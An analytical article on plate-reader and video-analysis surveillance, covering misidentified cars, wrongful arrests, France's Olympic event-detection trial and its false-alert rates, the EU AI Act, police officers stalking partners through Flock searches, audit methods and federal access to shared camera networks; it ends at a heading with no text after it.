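Even perfect recognition of make and colour leaves the problem that other cars look the same. Let *N* be the number of cars in a city that fit a description, including the wanted one. Let *s* be the chance that any one of the innocent cars passes a camera during the period searched, and *q* the chance that the wanted car does. Over many such searches, the share of hits that show the wanted car is:

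share = *q* / (*q* + (*N* − 1)*s*)

Suppose the city has a million cars, the wanted car has a 50% chance of appearing and each innocent match has a 4% chance.

| Description | Cars that fit | Innocent hits expected | Share of hits showing the wanted car |
|---|---|---|---|
| White saloon of a popular model | 2,000 | 80 | 0.6% |
| Red Alfa Romeo | 50 | 2 | 20% |
| Red Alfa Romeo with dark windows | 17 | 0.6 | 44% |

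The car numbers in this example are invented, but they show why a rare make can mislead. A detective who searches for a popular white saloon gets dozens of results and knows that most must be wrong. A search for a red Alfa Romeo may return a single car, which is easy to mistake for the wanted one even when the wanted car never passed a camera. In this example, a hit on make and colour alone would be wrong four times out of five.

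Such a hit can justify sending an officer to look at the car. To go further, the police need evidence that does not depend on its make or colour, such as a dent visible in both pictures, part of a plate or a plausible sequence of sightings. Tinted windows add little because many cars have them. Timing alone can rule out a hit, even for a rare car, if the car would have had to travel at 780 mph between sightings.

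### Volusia County: a maroon car and a black one

Investigators in Florida made a similar mistake despite having more evidence about the car. In October 2025 a driver caused a crash that killed three people near Deltona, in Volusia County, and left the scene. Hours later, investigators used Flock's plate readers to trace a Dodge Durango to an apartment complex in Palm Coast, according to the arrest affidavit published by FlaglerLive. The car's owner, Lindsey Isaacs, lived there.

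Isaacs's Durango was black and had no visible damage. The car that the fleeing driver hit had maroon paint on it, and a witness had described a maroon vehicle and given a partial plate number that did not match hers, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026). Troopers arrested Isaacs anyway, on April 17, 2026, on eight felony counts, including vehicular homicide. She spent 13 days in jail. Her lawyer helped clear her with a time-and-distance analysis, the same kind of check that would have shown that the San Diego match was wrong. Prosecutors dropped the charges against her and charged another driver, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *New suspect charged after wrongful arrest in deadly Flagler County crash*.

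The San Diego officers were looking for an armed man who had escaped minutes earlier. The Florida investigators had six months between the crash and the arrest, so haste cannot explain why they gave more weight to a sighting in the area than to the paint and the partial plate.

The Institute for Justice lists other people who went to jail after investigators misidentified a car or its driver from Flock's cameras. They include a doctoral student in Atlanta, held for 30 days over a road-rage shooting in 2024, and a man in Port Canaveral, Florida, held for 12 days after police relying on a camera mistook his car for one from an earlier chase. These detentions lasted far longer than most roadside stops over misread plates, because a suspect identified from a past sighting may have to prove, often from jail, where the car was on a particular day.

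## France: counting crowds and detecting events on public cameras

For the 2024 Paris Olympics, the French parliament authorised software that monitors public cameras for certain events and alerts a person when it detects one. The software is not used to identify anybody, so this analysis is more limited than that of the San Diego police, who used software to look for one particular car. CNIL, the French data protection authority, calls such cameras "augmented" in its legal guide, *Caméras « augmentées » sur la voie publique* (2024). The best evidence on how they performed is the official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), which gives false alerts by type of event.

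The national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them. Transport companies and towns had tried video-analysis software before the Olympics, but its legality was uncertain, according to a 2025 review by the Sénat, the upper house of parliament. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 gave them a legal basis for using it, with many conditions.

### Eight events and no faces

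A decree of August 2023 listed what the software could flag:

- abandoned objects
- weapons, carried or in use
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a sudden crowd movement
- too many people in one place
- a fire breaking out

Operators could use the software only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. It could run at and around the venues and on the public transport serving them. The law banned facial recognition, all other biometric identification and any link to other databases of personal information. An alert gave only the camera, the time and the type of event detected, and could not by itself justify a prosecution or any other decision about a person.

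Four organisations took part. The Paris police used up to about 190 cameras at once, SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP up to 300 each, and the town of Cannes 17. The three in the Paris region used software from the company Wintics, and Cannes used software from Videtics. Between April and December 2024, the four organisations used the software at 33 events, including concerts, the Olympics and Paralympics, the Cannes film festival and Christmas markets.

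The suppliers had trained the software in advance, and it did not learn from the footage. Before each event, staff drew detection zones on each camera's picture and set thresholds, such as the number of people per square metre that would trigger an alert.

### Counting across a line and estimating density

To count people or vehicles going through an entrance, software tracks each one from frame to frame. Someone draws a virtual line across the picture, and the software adds one to the count whenever a track crosses it. The direction of each crossing also shows who is going the wrong way.

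Suppose 100 people walk in. The software misses 12 who are hidden behind others, and counts 7 twice because it loses and re-detects them near the line. Its total is 100 − 12 + 7 = 95, which is only 5% too low even though it made 19 mistakes. Small errors cause more trouble when an organiser subtracts exits from entries to find out how many people are inside. If 10,000 people enter and leave a stadium, and the software counts 9,800 entries and 9,900 exits, the result is −100 people when the correct number is zero.

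In a packed crowd, bodies overlap too much for a detector to separate them, so researchers use density estimation. They mark every head in the training pictures with a dot and spread each dot into a small blob whose values add up to 1. A neural network learns to produce a map of these blobs from a new picture. Adding up the values in any part of the map gives the estimated number of people there. The method doesn't track individuals, so it can't count how many people pass in an hour.

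To turn the count into a density, the software also needs the zone's ground area. If it estimates 45 people in a zone that staff have measured as 9 square metres, it calculates a density of 5 people per square metre. If the zone really covers 12 square metres, the actual density is 3.75. The ground area is easy to misjudge because of perspective, since an area at the top of the picture usually covers more ground than one of the same size at the bottom.

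Camera position caused errors in the French trials. The Paris police had mounted their cameras high up, and the software had trouble separating people standing close together. Cameras too near the crowd showed only parts of bodies, which also made counting less reliable. The software performed much worse at night, even with infrared.

Overlapping cameras create a different error by counting some people twice. If two cameras each film 60 people and 20 people appear in both pictures, adding the counts gives 120 instead of 100. The usual remedy is to assign each patch of ground to one camera. Matching people between the two pictures would also work, but that requires re-identification.

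Researchers usually score counting by the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the mistake, and the root mean square error (RMSE), which gives large mistakes more weight. For *n* pictures with true counts *y* and estimates *ŷ*:

MAE = (1/*n*) Σ |*ŷ* − *y*|

RMSE = √((1/*n*) Σ (*ŷ* − *y*)²)

| Picture | True count | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet square | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Busy square | 200 | 180 | −20 |
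| Packed square | 600 | 540 | −60 |

Here the MAE is 30 and the RMSE about 37. Each of the three estimates is off by 10%, but the packed square accounts for two-thirds of the total error. On ShanghaiTech Part A, a public test set with an average of about 500 people per picture, leading models published between 2021 and 2023 had an MAE of roughly 50. An error of that size hardly matters when estimating attendance, but it could change whether a crowd is classed as dangerously dense.

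### How often the alerts were false

The French evaluation scored alerts rather than counts. An alert was true if the event was really there and false otherwise.

| Event | Operator and period | Alerts | False alerts | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd density | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 | 10% |
| Crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 | 12% |
| Forbidden area | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 324 | 21% |
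| Forbidden area | SNCF, six events | 893 | 233 | 26% |
| Abandoned objects | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 151 | 78% |
| Abandoned objects | SNCF, six events | 629 | 423 | 67% |
| Wrong way | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 | 0% |
| Crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 3 | 43% |

The figures are rough because each operator chose its own settings and its own definition of a true alert. SNCF's figures are also slightly inconsistent. It reported that more than 80% of its 989 alerts during the Olympics were true, which would require about 685 true alerts for forbidden areas, but it counted only 660 of those across all six events.

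Operators often set the crowd-density threshold high, for example at more than ten people with more than five per square metre, so the software flagged only severe crowding. This limited false alerts but may also have hidden real problems. The software produced no density alerts at the film festival. During trouble at the Gare de Lyon in Paris on 30 July 2024, none of the cameras set up to measure density had a view of any overcrowding.

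**Forbidden areas and wrong-way movement.** The Comité d'évaluation found the software most useful for detecting people in forbidden areas or moving the wrong way. SNCF's system detected a person on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord, whom police later arrested. Perspective caused many false alerts, because a person standing safely on a platform can appear to be on the track when their head and chest cover it in the picture. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the Olympic rowing site, moving branches, animals and insects set off alerts. Wrong-way detection was so sensitive that a single step in the wrong direction could trigger an alert. During a marathon, the permitted direction was reversed in the Cannes system.

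**Abandoned objects.** The software confused luggage with benches, bins, puddles and shadows, and sometimes with people sitting still, notably homeless people. It also failed to link a bag to its owner if the owner was out of view or wore a colour similar to the floor. During the Olympics, SNCF received 270 alerts for abandoned objects, of which 168 were false. Of the 102 true alerts, 81 were for cleaning equipment and 21 were of interest to its staff.

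Crowd-movement detection produced too few alerts to judge how well it worked. RATP set the speed threshold so high that it received no alerts during the Olympics. SNCF's software flagged people who were just walking in the same direction.

Only Cannes tested weapon detection. At the film festival, the software raised false weapon alerts for outstretched arms and for a man scratching his nose, and it missed some of the guns that police officers wore close to their bodies. Later, at the Christmas market, where the cameras were mounted lower, it detected soldiers' rifles and a blunt katana that somebody had won at a fairground stall.

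Both systems mistook headlights, flashing police lights and illuminated signs for fire. The Paris police dropped fall detection before live use because the software confused people with objects of similar size. In Cannes, fall detection identified a pavement as a fallen person.

Nobody systematically measured how many events the software missed. The committee had asked for staff to test it by leaving bags unattended or walking into forbidden areas, which would have been an easy way to find out.

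### Operators and critics on the results

Few alerts led to action. RATP recorded 1,569 true alerts during the Olympics and judged 14 worth passing to its security control room. Over the whole experiment it passed on 62, which it calls "operational interventions", but the committee says only some of them led anyone to intervene. SNCF reported seven interventions, six for people in forbidden areas and one for an abandoned object. The Paris police said 55 alerts during the Paralympics had led their control room to act, but the committee credits the software with only one police intervention.

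The operators blame the exceptional number of police and staff on duty, who usually saw problems first. This is plausible, because the police found the software most useful at Vaires-sur-Marne, where nobody was permanently stationed on a large uninhabited island. But it does not explain the false alerts for abandoned objects. RATP nevertheless calls that function "extremely precious". An employee can check an alert with a quick look at a screen, while an unexplained bag can stop trains, and SNCF sets up a security cordon around some 14,000 abandoned objects a year. So the software may still be worth having even if most of its alerts are false, provided there are few enough to check.

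The number of alerts probably explains much of the difference in staff opinion. SNCF's system sent about 28 a day, and five of its six camera operators wanted the trials to continue. In Cannes, 17 cameras sent 37,194 alerts during the 13-day festival, or about two a minute, and only one officer per shift received them. The officers processed 25,639 of the alerts, none of which required anyone to go to the scene. The police called the workload "discouraging", but became more positive after later trials with fewer alerts.

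Civil-liberties groups objected to the purpose of the experiment as well as its results. The association La Quadrature du Net told the committee that the Olympics were a pretext for introducing a technology that would lead to facial recognition. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human-rights group, feared that operators would rely on the machine instead of looking for themselves. In an opinion that the committee quotes, the national human-rights commission (CNCDH, 2024) also warned that people tend to trust a computer's alerts.

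The committee found no unlawful use of the software. When fibre-optic cables were damaged on three nights during the Olympics, the Paris police considered using the software but decided that the law did not clearly allow it. Officers went through the footage themselves and found that a marten had damaged the cables.

The operators' wishes give more support to the critics' fear of expansion. SNCF's camera operators wanted to search for people automatically in live footage, and RATP wanted to follow individuals without using biometrics. Police in Cannes wanted to track licence plates and search for vehicles by description, such as a white lorry or a red car. These uses would turn a system that detects events into the kind of search tool that San Diego used.

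### The extensions and the Constitutional Council

The Conseil constitutionnel (2023), which rules on whether French laws respect the constitution, upheld article 10 on 17 May 2023. OLN (2023), a group of associations, had submitted arguments against it. The council relied on the limits written into the law, including the ban on facial recognition and the requirement for human control. It added the condition that a prefect, the state's local representative, must end an authorisation immediately once the reasons for it no longer apply.

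The experiment expired on 31 March 2025. Parliament had added an extension to a law on transport security, but on 24 April the council struck it out because it had not even an indirect link to the original bill (La Quadrature du Net, 2025). The ruling was procedural and left parliament free to try again.

The renewal was part of a law for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. Officials argued that the software would suit large, unfenced mountain sites, which resemble Vaires-sur-Marne more than central Paris. Opponents tried to remove the renewal during the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025), where one deputy said that some towns were already using such software illegally. The renewal passed and runs until 31 December 2027.

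Within months the government sought to prolong and widen the experiment through article 19 of a public-order bill, which was debated on 20 May 2026 (Sénat, *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates*, 2026). The Senate's version moved the end date to 2030 and added certain buildings to the permitted places. In the lower house, the law committee deleted the article at the request of Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues, who called the software's ineffectiveness fairly flagrant in *Amendement n°CL318*. The government then proposed restoring the article with an end date of 31 December 2030, while Amirshahi, Arrighi and colleagues proposed keeping 2027. All of these proposals concern what happens after 2027, so the experiment remains lawful in December 2026 whichever date applies.

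Some uses fall outside the experiment. In December 2024 the CNIL ordered the interior ministry and six municipalities to correct breaches in their use of BriefCam, a program that analyses recorded video. Jusquiame (2026) reported in *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique* that Toulouse had also tried a disputed video-analysis program. A separate bill would allow event detection in shops, with safeguards taken from article 10, according to a committee report of the Assemblée nationale.

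### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, applies its strictest camera rules to remote biometric identification. This means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Biometric data come from a person's body or behaviour, such as their face or the way they walk. Counting people and reading licence plates generally fall outside these rules, because counting software does not compare people with a database and a plate is not biometric data. A plate reader that also recognised drivers' faces would fall under these rules, and European data protection law covers stored plates in any case.

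Since February 2025 the Act has banned police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must permit the use, and a judge or independent authority must approve it. The Act also bans collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases, and using biometric data to infer people's race, religion or political opinions. It classes identifying faces in recorded video as high-risk but does not ban it.

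The French experiment is stricter because it allows no facial recognition even in these exceptional cases. It also bans tracking people by their clothes. SNCF and RATP cancelled tests of software that searched for people by clothing colour and general shape, although both companies regarded the method as non-biometric.

The Act's other high-risk uses are more likely to affect event detection and plate reading. They include police use of software to assess a person's risk of offending or becoming a victim, or to profile people during an investigation. A program that used stored plate reads to predict a driver's habits could qualify, but one that only turned plates into text probably would not. Vehicle-counting software could qualify if it were a safety component in road traffic management.

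The Comité d'évaluation thought the French system was probably not high-risk, because it improved the result of an already completed human activity. This argument is weak, since the software selects which camera an operator looks at before the operator has looked at anything. A better argument is that the software detects a bag or a crowd and does not assess anyone's risk of committing a crime.

Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design for accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. Police and other users must assign trained people to supervise the system. For the uses described here, these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the 2026 changes to the Act postponed them to 2 December 2027. If the French experiment ends on 31 December 2027, these duties could apply to it for only its last four weeks.

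## Police officers who searched for partners and acquaintances

The French software flagged events but did not identify anyone. American police can search for a particular car, and some officers have used these searches to follow people they know. This kind of abuse does not depend on errors, and accurate cameras make it easier.

In September 2026, Police Chief Paul Joseph of San Jose, California, said he had fired an officer over such a search. Police said the officer was off duty when he used his own phone to look up the car of a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence. He told the cousin where the car was, and the cousin tracked her down, according to ABC7's *San Jose police officer fired for allegedly sharing Flock camera data* (2026).

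The department referred the officer to the state body that certifies police, which could bar him from police work in California. The department also banned officers from using Flock on personal devices and began testing software that flags searches with no apparent lawful purpose.

### The gap in California's criminal law

Neither the officer nor his cousin had faced charges when the firing became public. Steven Clark, a former prosecutor, told ABC7 that misusing the database was not a crime because the officer had permission to use it. California's law on unauthorised searches of police databases doesn't cover plate-reader data, as Lartey (2026) explains in *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech*.

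The law has apparently not changed since. A bill that would have guarded against misuse by officers passed the state senate but died about a week before the firing became public. CalMatters' *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026) reports that California had failed to regulate plate readers for the fifth year in a row. Later that month, San Jose's mayor and vice mayor proposed asking the legislature for criminal penalties, according to KQED's *It's Not Illegal for California Police to Misuse Flock Data*.

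Californian prosecutors can still act when the searches are part of another offence. In Riverside County, a jury convicted a former deputy, Alexander Vanny, on ten charges, including stalking and unauthorised access to electronic data. Prosecutors said he had used Flock in a months-long campaign against his former fiancée, and he received six years in prison, according to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). In Costa Mesa, an officer who had tracked his mistress pleaded guilty to several charges in April 2026. The legal gap matters most in cases like San Jose's, where the officer only runs the searches and someone else follows the target.

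### Similar searches, different penalties

Michael Steffman, the police chief of Braselton, Georgia, searched for the plates of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. In July 2024 he texted the former girlfriend that he had used Flock, but insisted it was a single lapse. She discovered the real number on Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects search logs released under public-records laws.

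She asked for a restraining order in August 2025, but the judge refused because she had no proof of continuing abuse. Her complaint to the sheriff then led to a state investigation, and in November agents arrested Steffman on charges including stalking and plate-reader misuse. He died in April 2026, before trial, in what officials called a suicide.

Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, has cited a case closely resembling this one as evidence that the safeguards work, because investigators used the audit log. But the searches went on for about 13 months, and the investigation began with the victim's complaint. The police chief himself was in charge of preventing misuse in Braselton.

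Another police chief, Lee Nygaard of Sedgwick, Kansas, searched for his former girlfriend and her new boyfriend more than 200 times over several months. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* says he resigned, but the Post, apparently describing the same case, reports that the town fired him. In Kechi, Kansas, Lieutenant Victor Heiar tracked his estranged wife and sent her messages demanding to know where she had taken their children. She gave the messages to investigators. Heiar lost his job, pleaded guilty to computer crime and stalking, and received 18 months' probation.

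In Jerome County, Idaho, Sheriff George Oppedyk used a plate-reader system to search for his wife's car hundreds of times. According to his successor, he was still doing so several times a day after a prosecutor complained to the state attorney general. Oppedyk said he was testing the system's reliability. The attorney general brought no charges, saying that plate-reader misuse was not a separate crime in Idaho. Oppedyk left office two years early. In Fort Bend County, Texas, a lieutenant who monitored several people dozens of times was suspended for two days.

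### Two counts and no rate

By August 2026 The Washington Post had found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of using plate readers without authorisation. Its reporters read thousands of pages of police and court records and interviewed seven alleged victims. In 26 cases, investigators said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners, those partners' new partners or women they wanted to meet. In the other cases, authorities had not always said whom the officer was looking for. Officers used Flock in 46 of the cases.

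The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) is larger because it also includes misreads, wrongful stops, forbidden data sharing and officers who looked up their own cars. It had 197 entries in early September and 279 by mid-October. The institute, which is suing over plate readers, collects cases from news reports and public records and usually makes one entry per officer. Its separate list of romantic stalking cases has about 90 entries, some added in November.

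The count rose by 82 incidents in about six weeks, but misuse may not have risen that fast, because some of the new entries describe searches from previous years and many followed audits or reporters' questions. Cases also cluster in particular places. Eight officers in DeKalb County, Georgia, were suspended, and at least five in Indianapolis face criminal charges. Officers in these places may be unusually bad, or the places may simply have looked harder for misuse.

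Flock says misuse involves a small share of its 140,000 active users. David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Flock, called such cases "truly a nonissue". Dividing the Post's 46 Flock cases by the number of active users gives about one user in 3,000, but this would be the true rate only if the authorities had caught everybody. If they caught one in ten, the rate would be about one in 300. The cases also span several years, during which the number of users changed. To estimate the true rate, auditors would have to take a random sample of searches from many departments and check each one against case files and officers' personal connections.

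### What an audit log can show

A department can sort its audit log by officer to see who searched most, or by plate to see whether one car keeps appearing.

San Jose's log of searches by its own users had about 238,000 entries in 11 months, according to HaveIBeenFlocked's *Data update* (2026). At about 700 entries a day, a supervisor who spent one minute on each would need about 12 hours a day, so in practice a human reviewer can check only a sample.

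Suppose a reviewer checks a random 1% of searches and recognises an improper one with probability *c*. An officer who makes *n* improper searches is caught with probability 1 − (1 − 0.01*c*)ⁿ.

| Improper searches | Reviewer recognises all of them | Reviewer recognises one in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 0.15% |
| 200 | 87% | 10% |
| 600 | 99.8% | 26% |

The 1% and one-in-20 figures are invented, but they show that sampling works only if a reviewer can tell a bad search from a good one. Even a perfect reviewer would usually miss an officer who made three bad searches, which may be enough to find someone.

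### Why improper searches look normal

A former girlfriend's plate looks like any other in the search log, so reviewers depend on the stated reason for the search, which officers type themselves. In Norfolk, Virginia, officers entered "cj", "stolen" or "inv" as the reason for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years, according to the Institute for Justice. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" and nobody noticed. In Joplin, Missouri, an advocacy group found that 85% of searches had a one-word reason and fewer than 3% were linked to a criminal case.

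Officers can also give a specific but false reason for a search. In Menasha, Wisconsin, an officer admitted labelling searches for his then girlfriend as "welfare" checks, according to the criminal complaint. He has pleaded not guilty to misconduct in office. A false case number would be harder to spot, because an officer could copy the number of another real case, and a reviewer would have to open that file to see that the plate was unrelated.

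The account name in a search log may also be misleading. In Indianapolis, prosecutors accuse Matthew Binford of tracking his ex-wife more than 1,000 times with another officer's login. A deputy in Hall County, Georgia, ran ten searches for a colleague who had no access. In Akron, Ohio, an officer could still search while on leave after a fatal shooting, and again during a suspension that followed sexual assault allegations. To catch these cases, a reviewer would need duty rosters and login records as well as the search log.

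Many departments seem not to have checked their officers' searches at all. In Katy, Texas, an officer allegedly searched for his former partner more than 2,000 times in 11 months, about six times a day. In Lufkin, Texas, an officer faces 100 felony counts over more than 10,000 alleged searches for a former girlfriend and her acquaintances. Even a simple list of the most-searched plates should have exposed both officers.

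A separate inquiry found that a Milwaukee internal-affairs detective who had investigated another officer's misuse of Flock had also misused it. The detective now faces charges of misconduct and GPS tracking.

### Case numbers and automatic flags

Jay Stanley of the ACLU wants every search to require a criminal case number, which would make lying harder and detection easier. Flock has offered this as an optional setting since 2025. A written rule alone is not enough. In Alexandria, Virginia, a newspaper found at least 56 apparent misuses. Most were searches without the case number or adequate explanation that the department's policy required.

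Software could require officers to enter a case number before searching, but it would also have to reject made-up numbers and numbers for cases assigned to somebody else. Emergencies would need an exception, since an officer looking for a kidnapped child may not have a case number yet. A supervisor could review those searches the next day.

In April 2026 Flock introduced "audit assistance", which looks for repeated or off-duty searches and notifies supervisors. The police in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after the feature flagged signs of misconduct. But it is voluntary, and only about one agency in four had turned it on by August.

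Such a tool should easily catch 600 searches, many of them in the middle of the night. It might also have flagged the San Jose officer for searching while off duty, even if he made only a few searches. But it would flag detectives who legitimately check a suspect's plate every day, so someone still has to review the results. In Braselton, that person might have been Steffman, the chief himself, so alerts about a chief should go to somebody outside the department.

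Searching the logs for suspicious words is a much weaker method. The Ark, a newspaper, audited searches of plate-reader data from Tiburon, California, and found that the police department's own keywords would have missed nearly 97% of those it considered potentially illegal. Other agencies ran these searches, but an officer looking for a former partner is just as unlikely to type an incriminating word. According to Local News Matters, critics also say that Flock has made audits harder by removing data from the logs, and the EFF considers the removal a breach of Californian law.

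### Outside audits and notice to victims

Internal investigations first uncovered only a few of the stalking cases the Institute for Justice had analysed by early September. Most came to light after victims complained. Departments have since found more through their own audits, and reporters have found several by studying the logs. TCPalm journalists noticed unusual patterns in a Florida sheriff's data, which led to the arrest of a deputy accused of searching 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. A Washington Post reporter's question prompted an investigation of an officer in Georgetown, Indiana.

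This is the best evidence for letting outsiders check the logs. They have less reason to protect an officer and can ask why one plate appears hundreds of times. But they can't spot repeated searches for the same car without seeing the plates, and San Jose removed all plates and search reasons from its first public release. Publishing every plate would create a different privacy problem and could warn suspects, so an independent auditor with confidential access may be a better choice.

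Victims have an advantage in detecting misuse because they know which officer might be looking for them. In Milwaukee, two people found their plates on the website Have I Been Flocked and exposed an officer who had allegedly searched for them nearly 180 times in two months. The police department then withdrew Flock access from most of its officers.

The website works only if a department has released readable logs and the victim thinks to check them. Departments could instead notify people once an investigation confirms misuse, or let them request records of searches about them after a delay that protects active cases. When the Braselton judge refused to help a woman who lacked evidence, that evidence was in her former boyfriend's search log.

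### Access limits and criminal penalties

San Jose's ban on personal devices makes off-duty searches less convenient, but an officer can still run an improper search at work. The city's police chief had earlier proposed keeping plate reads for 30 days instead of a year, according to ABC7 News' *San Jose City Council approves plan to restrict Flock camera data, usage*. Shorter retention limits how much of a person's past movements an officer can look up, but it would not have protected the woman in the San Jose case, because the cousin wanted her current location.

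The Institute for Justice wants police to need a warrant, so an officer would have to convince a judge before searching. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia who advises agencies and technology vendors, objects that this could delay the response to an urgent threat. An emergency exception would partly address this concern, though officers could misuse it.

At least eight states have made plate-reader misuse a crime, according to New York University's Policing Project. Prosecutors in Georgia, one of those states, have charged many officers specifically with misusing plate readers. Such a law would help in a case like San Jose's, because prosecutors wouldn't also have to prove stalking. Georgia's many cases show that its law has not prevented misuse, although their number may also reflect more active enforcement. Langley told the Post that Flock cannot change people but can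 make officers know "you will be held accountable", though an officer who has run thousands of searches without hearing from a supervisor has little reason to believe that.

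## Searches for immigration and abortion cases across agencies

An officer who tracks a former partner has no police purpose. A search for an immigrant, or for a woman who has had an abortion, is harder to judge, because the officer may be doing what their own department wants while using cameras owned by a city in another state, where the police would have refused to help.

### How a town's cameras join a national network

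A police department with Flock cameras can keep its licence-plate reads private or share them with other agencies. The narrowest sharing option is one-to-one, in which the department selects each agency by name. It can also share with every agency in its state or within a chosen distance. The widest option, national lookup, gives participating agencies across the country access. A department can turn it on by ticking a single box, according to *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a University of Washington Center for Human Rights study of Flock's customers in Washington State.

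404 Media's *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool* explains that an agency can search the national pool of licence-plate reads only if it shares its own. A detective who wants to follow a car across a state line therefore has a good reason to opt in to sharing, but doing so lets officers in thousands of other places search the cameras in the detective's town.

One search can cover thousands of camera networks. In Renton, near Seattle, 91 organisations shared their networks directly with the police, but officers ran searches across as many as 6,511 networks. For a time, federal agents could also search on this scale using their own accounts. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which includes the Border Patrol, regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras, according to 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*.

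Flock gives each customer two monthly logs, one of searches by the customer's own officers and one of searches by outsiders. A separate report lists the customer's one-to-one partners. A nationwide search appears in the outsider log of every network it covers, so thousands of departments could object to it, but each has little reason to think that checking an outsider's search is its job.

### Border Patrol in Washington State's logs

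In July 2025 the Washington researchers asked 48 police agencies for these logs and reports. Some records officers did not seem to know how to produce them. Five cities refused to release their logs of outside searches, arguing that their agencies had never reviewed them, and so conceded that nobody was checking who searched the cameras from outside.

The researchers obtained outside logs from 22 agencies, along with sharing reports from some others. They sorted the access they found into three kinds.

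| Researchers' term | What happened | Agencies affected |
|---|---|---|
| Front door | The agency shared its network one-to-one with the Border Patrol | At least 8 |
| Back door | The Border Patrol searched the network without being a listed partner | At least 10 |
| Side door | Local police searched the network for reasons such as "ICE" or "immigration" | 19 |

ICE is Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that arrests and deports immigrants inside the country. The groups overlap, and the Border Patrol appeared in 17 of the 22 logs. Between May and August 2025, dozens of its agents ran thousands of searches. Some gave reasons that suggest ordinary crime, such as "narcotics trafficking". Others typed "immigration" or just "usbp", the agency's initials. The logs record the searches but not their results, so they don't show whether any led to an arrest.

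Renton's police department had presumably joined national lookup, which then included federal users. Its officers could search thousands of networks that had not shared with them directly, and only agencies that share nationally can search nationally. This would explain the Border Patrol's access more simply than a "back door" opened without the department's consent, though the evidence fits both. The researchers could not tell whether anyone in Renton had ticked the box to join.

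The "front door" cases are also less clear than they look. Police in Renton, Auburn and Lakewood said they had not known about the federal searches until the researchers told them, according to Government Technology's *Feds Searched Security Systems at Washington Police Agencies*. But Auburn and Lakewood were among the eight agencies that had shared directly with the Border Patrol. Someone there may have accepted a request without noticing who sent it, or the system may have approved it automatically.

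The researchers found only one case in which a Washington agency clearly searched on ICE's behalf. On May 23, 2025, a user at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches across 89 networks and gave "ICE" as the reason. State law bars local police from spending resources on civil immigration enforcement, and the researchers think the searches almost certainly broke it. Other searches are ambiguous. Police in Kent twice entered "HSI assist", meaning Homeland Security Investigations, which investigates trafficking and child exploitation but had moved most of its investigators to deportation work. Most of the "side door" exposure came from police in other states, where helping ICE is often legal.

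Only the logs from Olympia, Mount Vernon and Kittitas County contained no Border Patrol or other immigration searches. The researchers attribute this to the agencies' policy of sharing only within Washington. But according to their own table, Kittitas County listed partners outside the state, and it supplied a log for just one month. Renton listed no partners outside Washington and was still searched, so a short list of partners does not protect an agency's data when national lookup is on.

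Flock Safety complained of "many mischaracterizations and factual errors" in its *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025) and said the researchers had not contacted it. But two months earlier, its chief executive had admitted in *Ensuring Local Compliance* (Langley, 2025) that some of Flock's public statements about federal agencies had been inaccurate. Flock had run limited pilots with CBP and Homeland Security Investigations, aimed at human trafficking and fentanyl, and had not given federal users separate permissions.

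### How Mountain View found out

Police in Mountain View, in Silicon Valley, audited their Flock system regularly, but they mostly checked their own officers' searches and missed outside access for more than a year. A local newspaper's request for the department's records in July 2025 helped prompt a deeper review, according to Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026).

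According to the City of Mountain View, that review found that Flock had turned on the nationwide setting for one camera without the department's permission or knowledge. The setting was on from August to November 2024. The federal users in that period included two offices of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, two Air Force bases and the Lake Mead National Recreation Area in Nevada. Flock had not kept the records that would show whether any of them received plate data from the camera.

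Agencies within California had much wider access. A statewide search function had been on since the first camera went up in August 2024, San José Spotlight reported, even though the police had set up their own access controls. More than 250 Californian agencies used it to run about 600,000 searches, and it covered 29 of the city's 30 cameras, according to the City of Berkeley (2026).

That averages about 1,100 searches a day, too many to review one by one. But a list of the agencies searching would have been enough to find this problem, since the police had never agreed to give an Air Force base access.

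The police chief, Mike Canfield, still called plate readers essential, but he switched off all 30 cameras on February 2, 2026, saying he had lost confidence in Flock. The case also weakens the company's claim that customers alone decide who sees their data. A Flock spokeswoman had told NPR that the company never opted agencies into sharing they had not chosen. NPR added a clarification to *Some sanctuary states discover feds mining local license plate data* (2025), saying that Flock had already admitted one such case, the wrong setting in San Diego. Redwood City Pulse reports that San Francisco, Menlo Park and Richmond have also identified unauthorised or improper access to plate data.

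### A Texas search after an abortion

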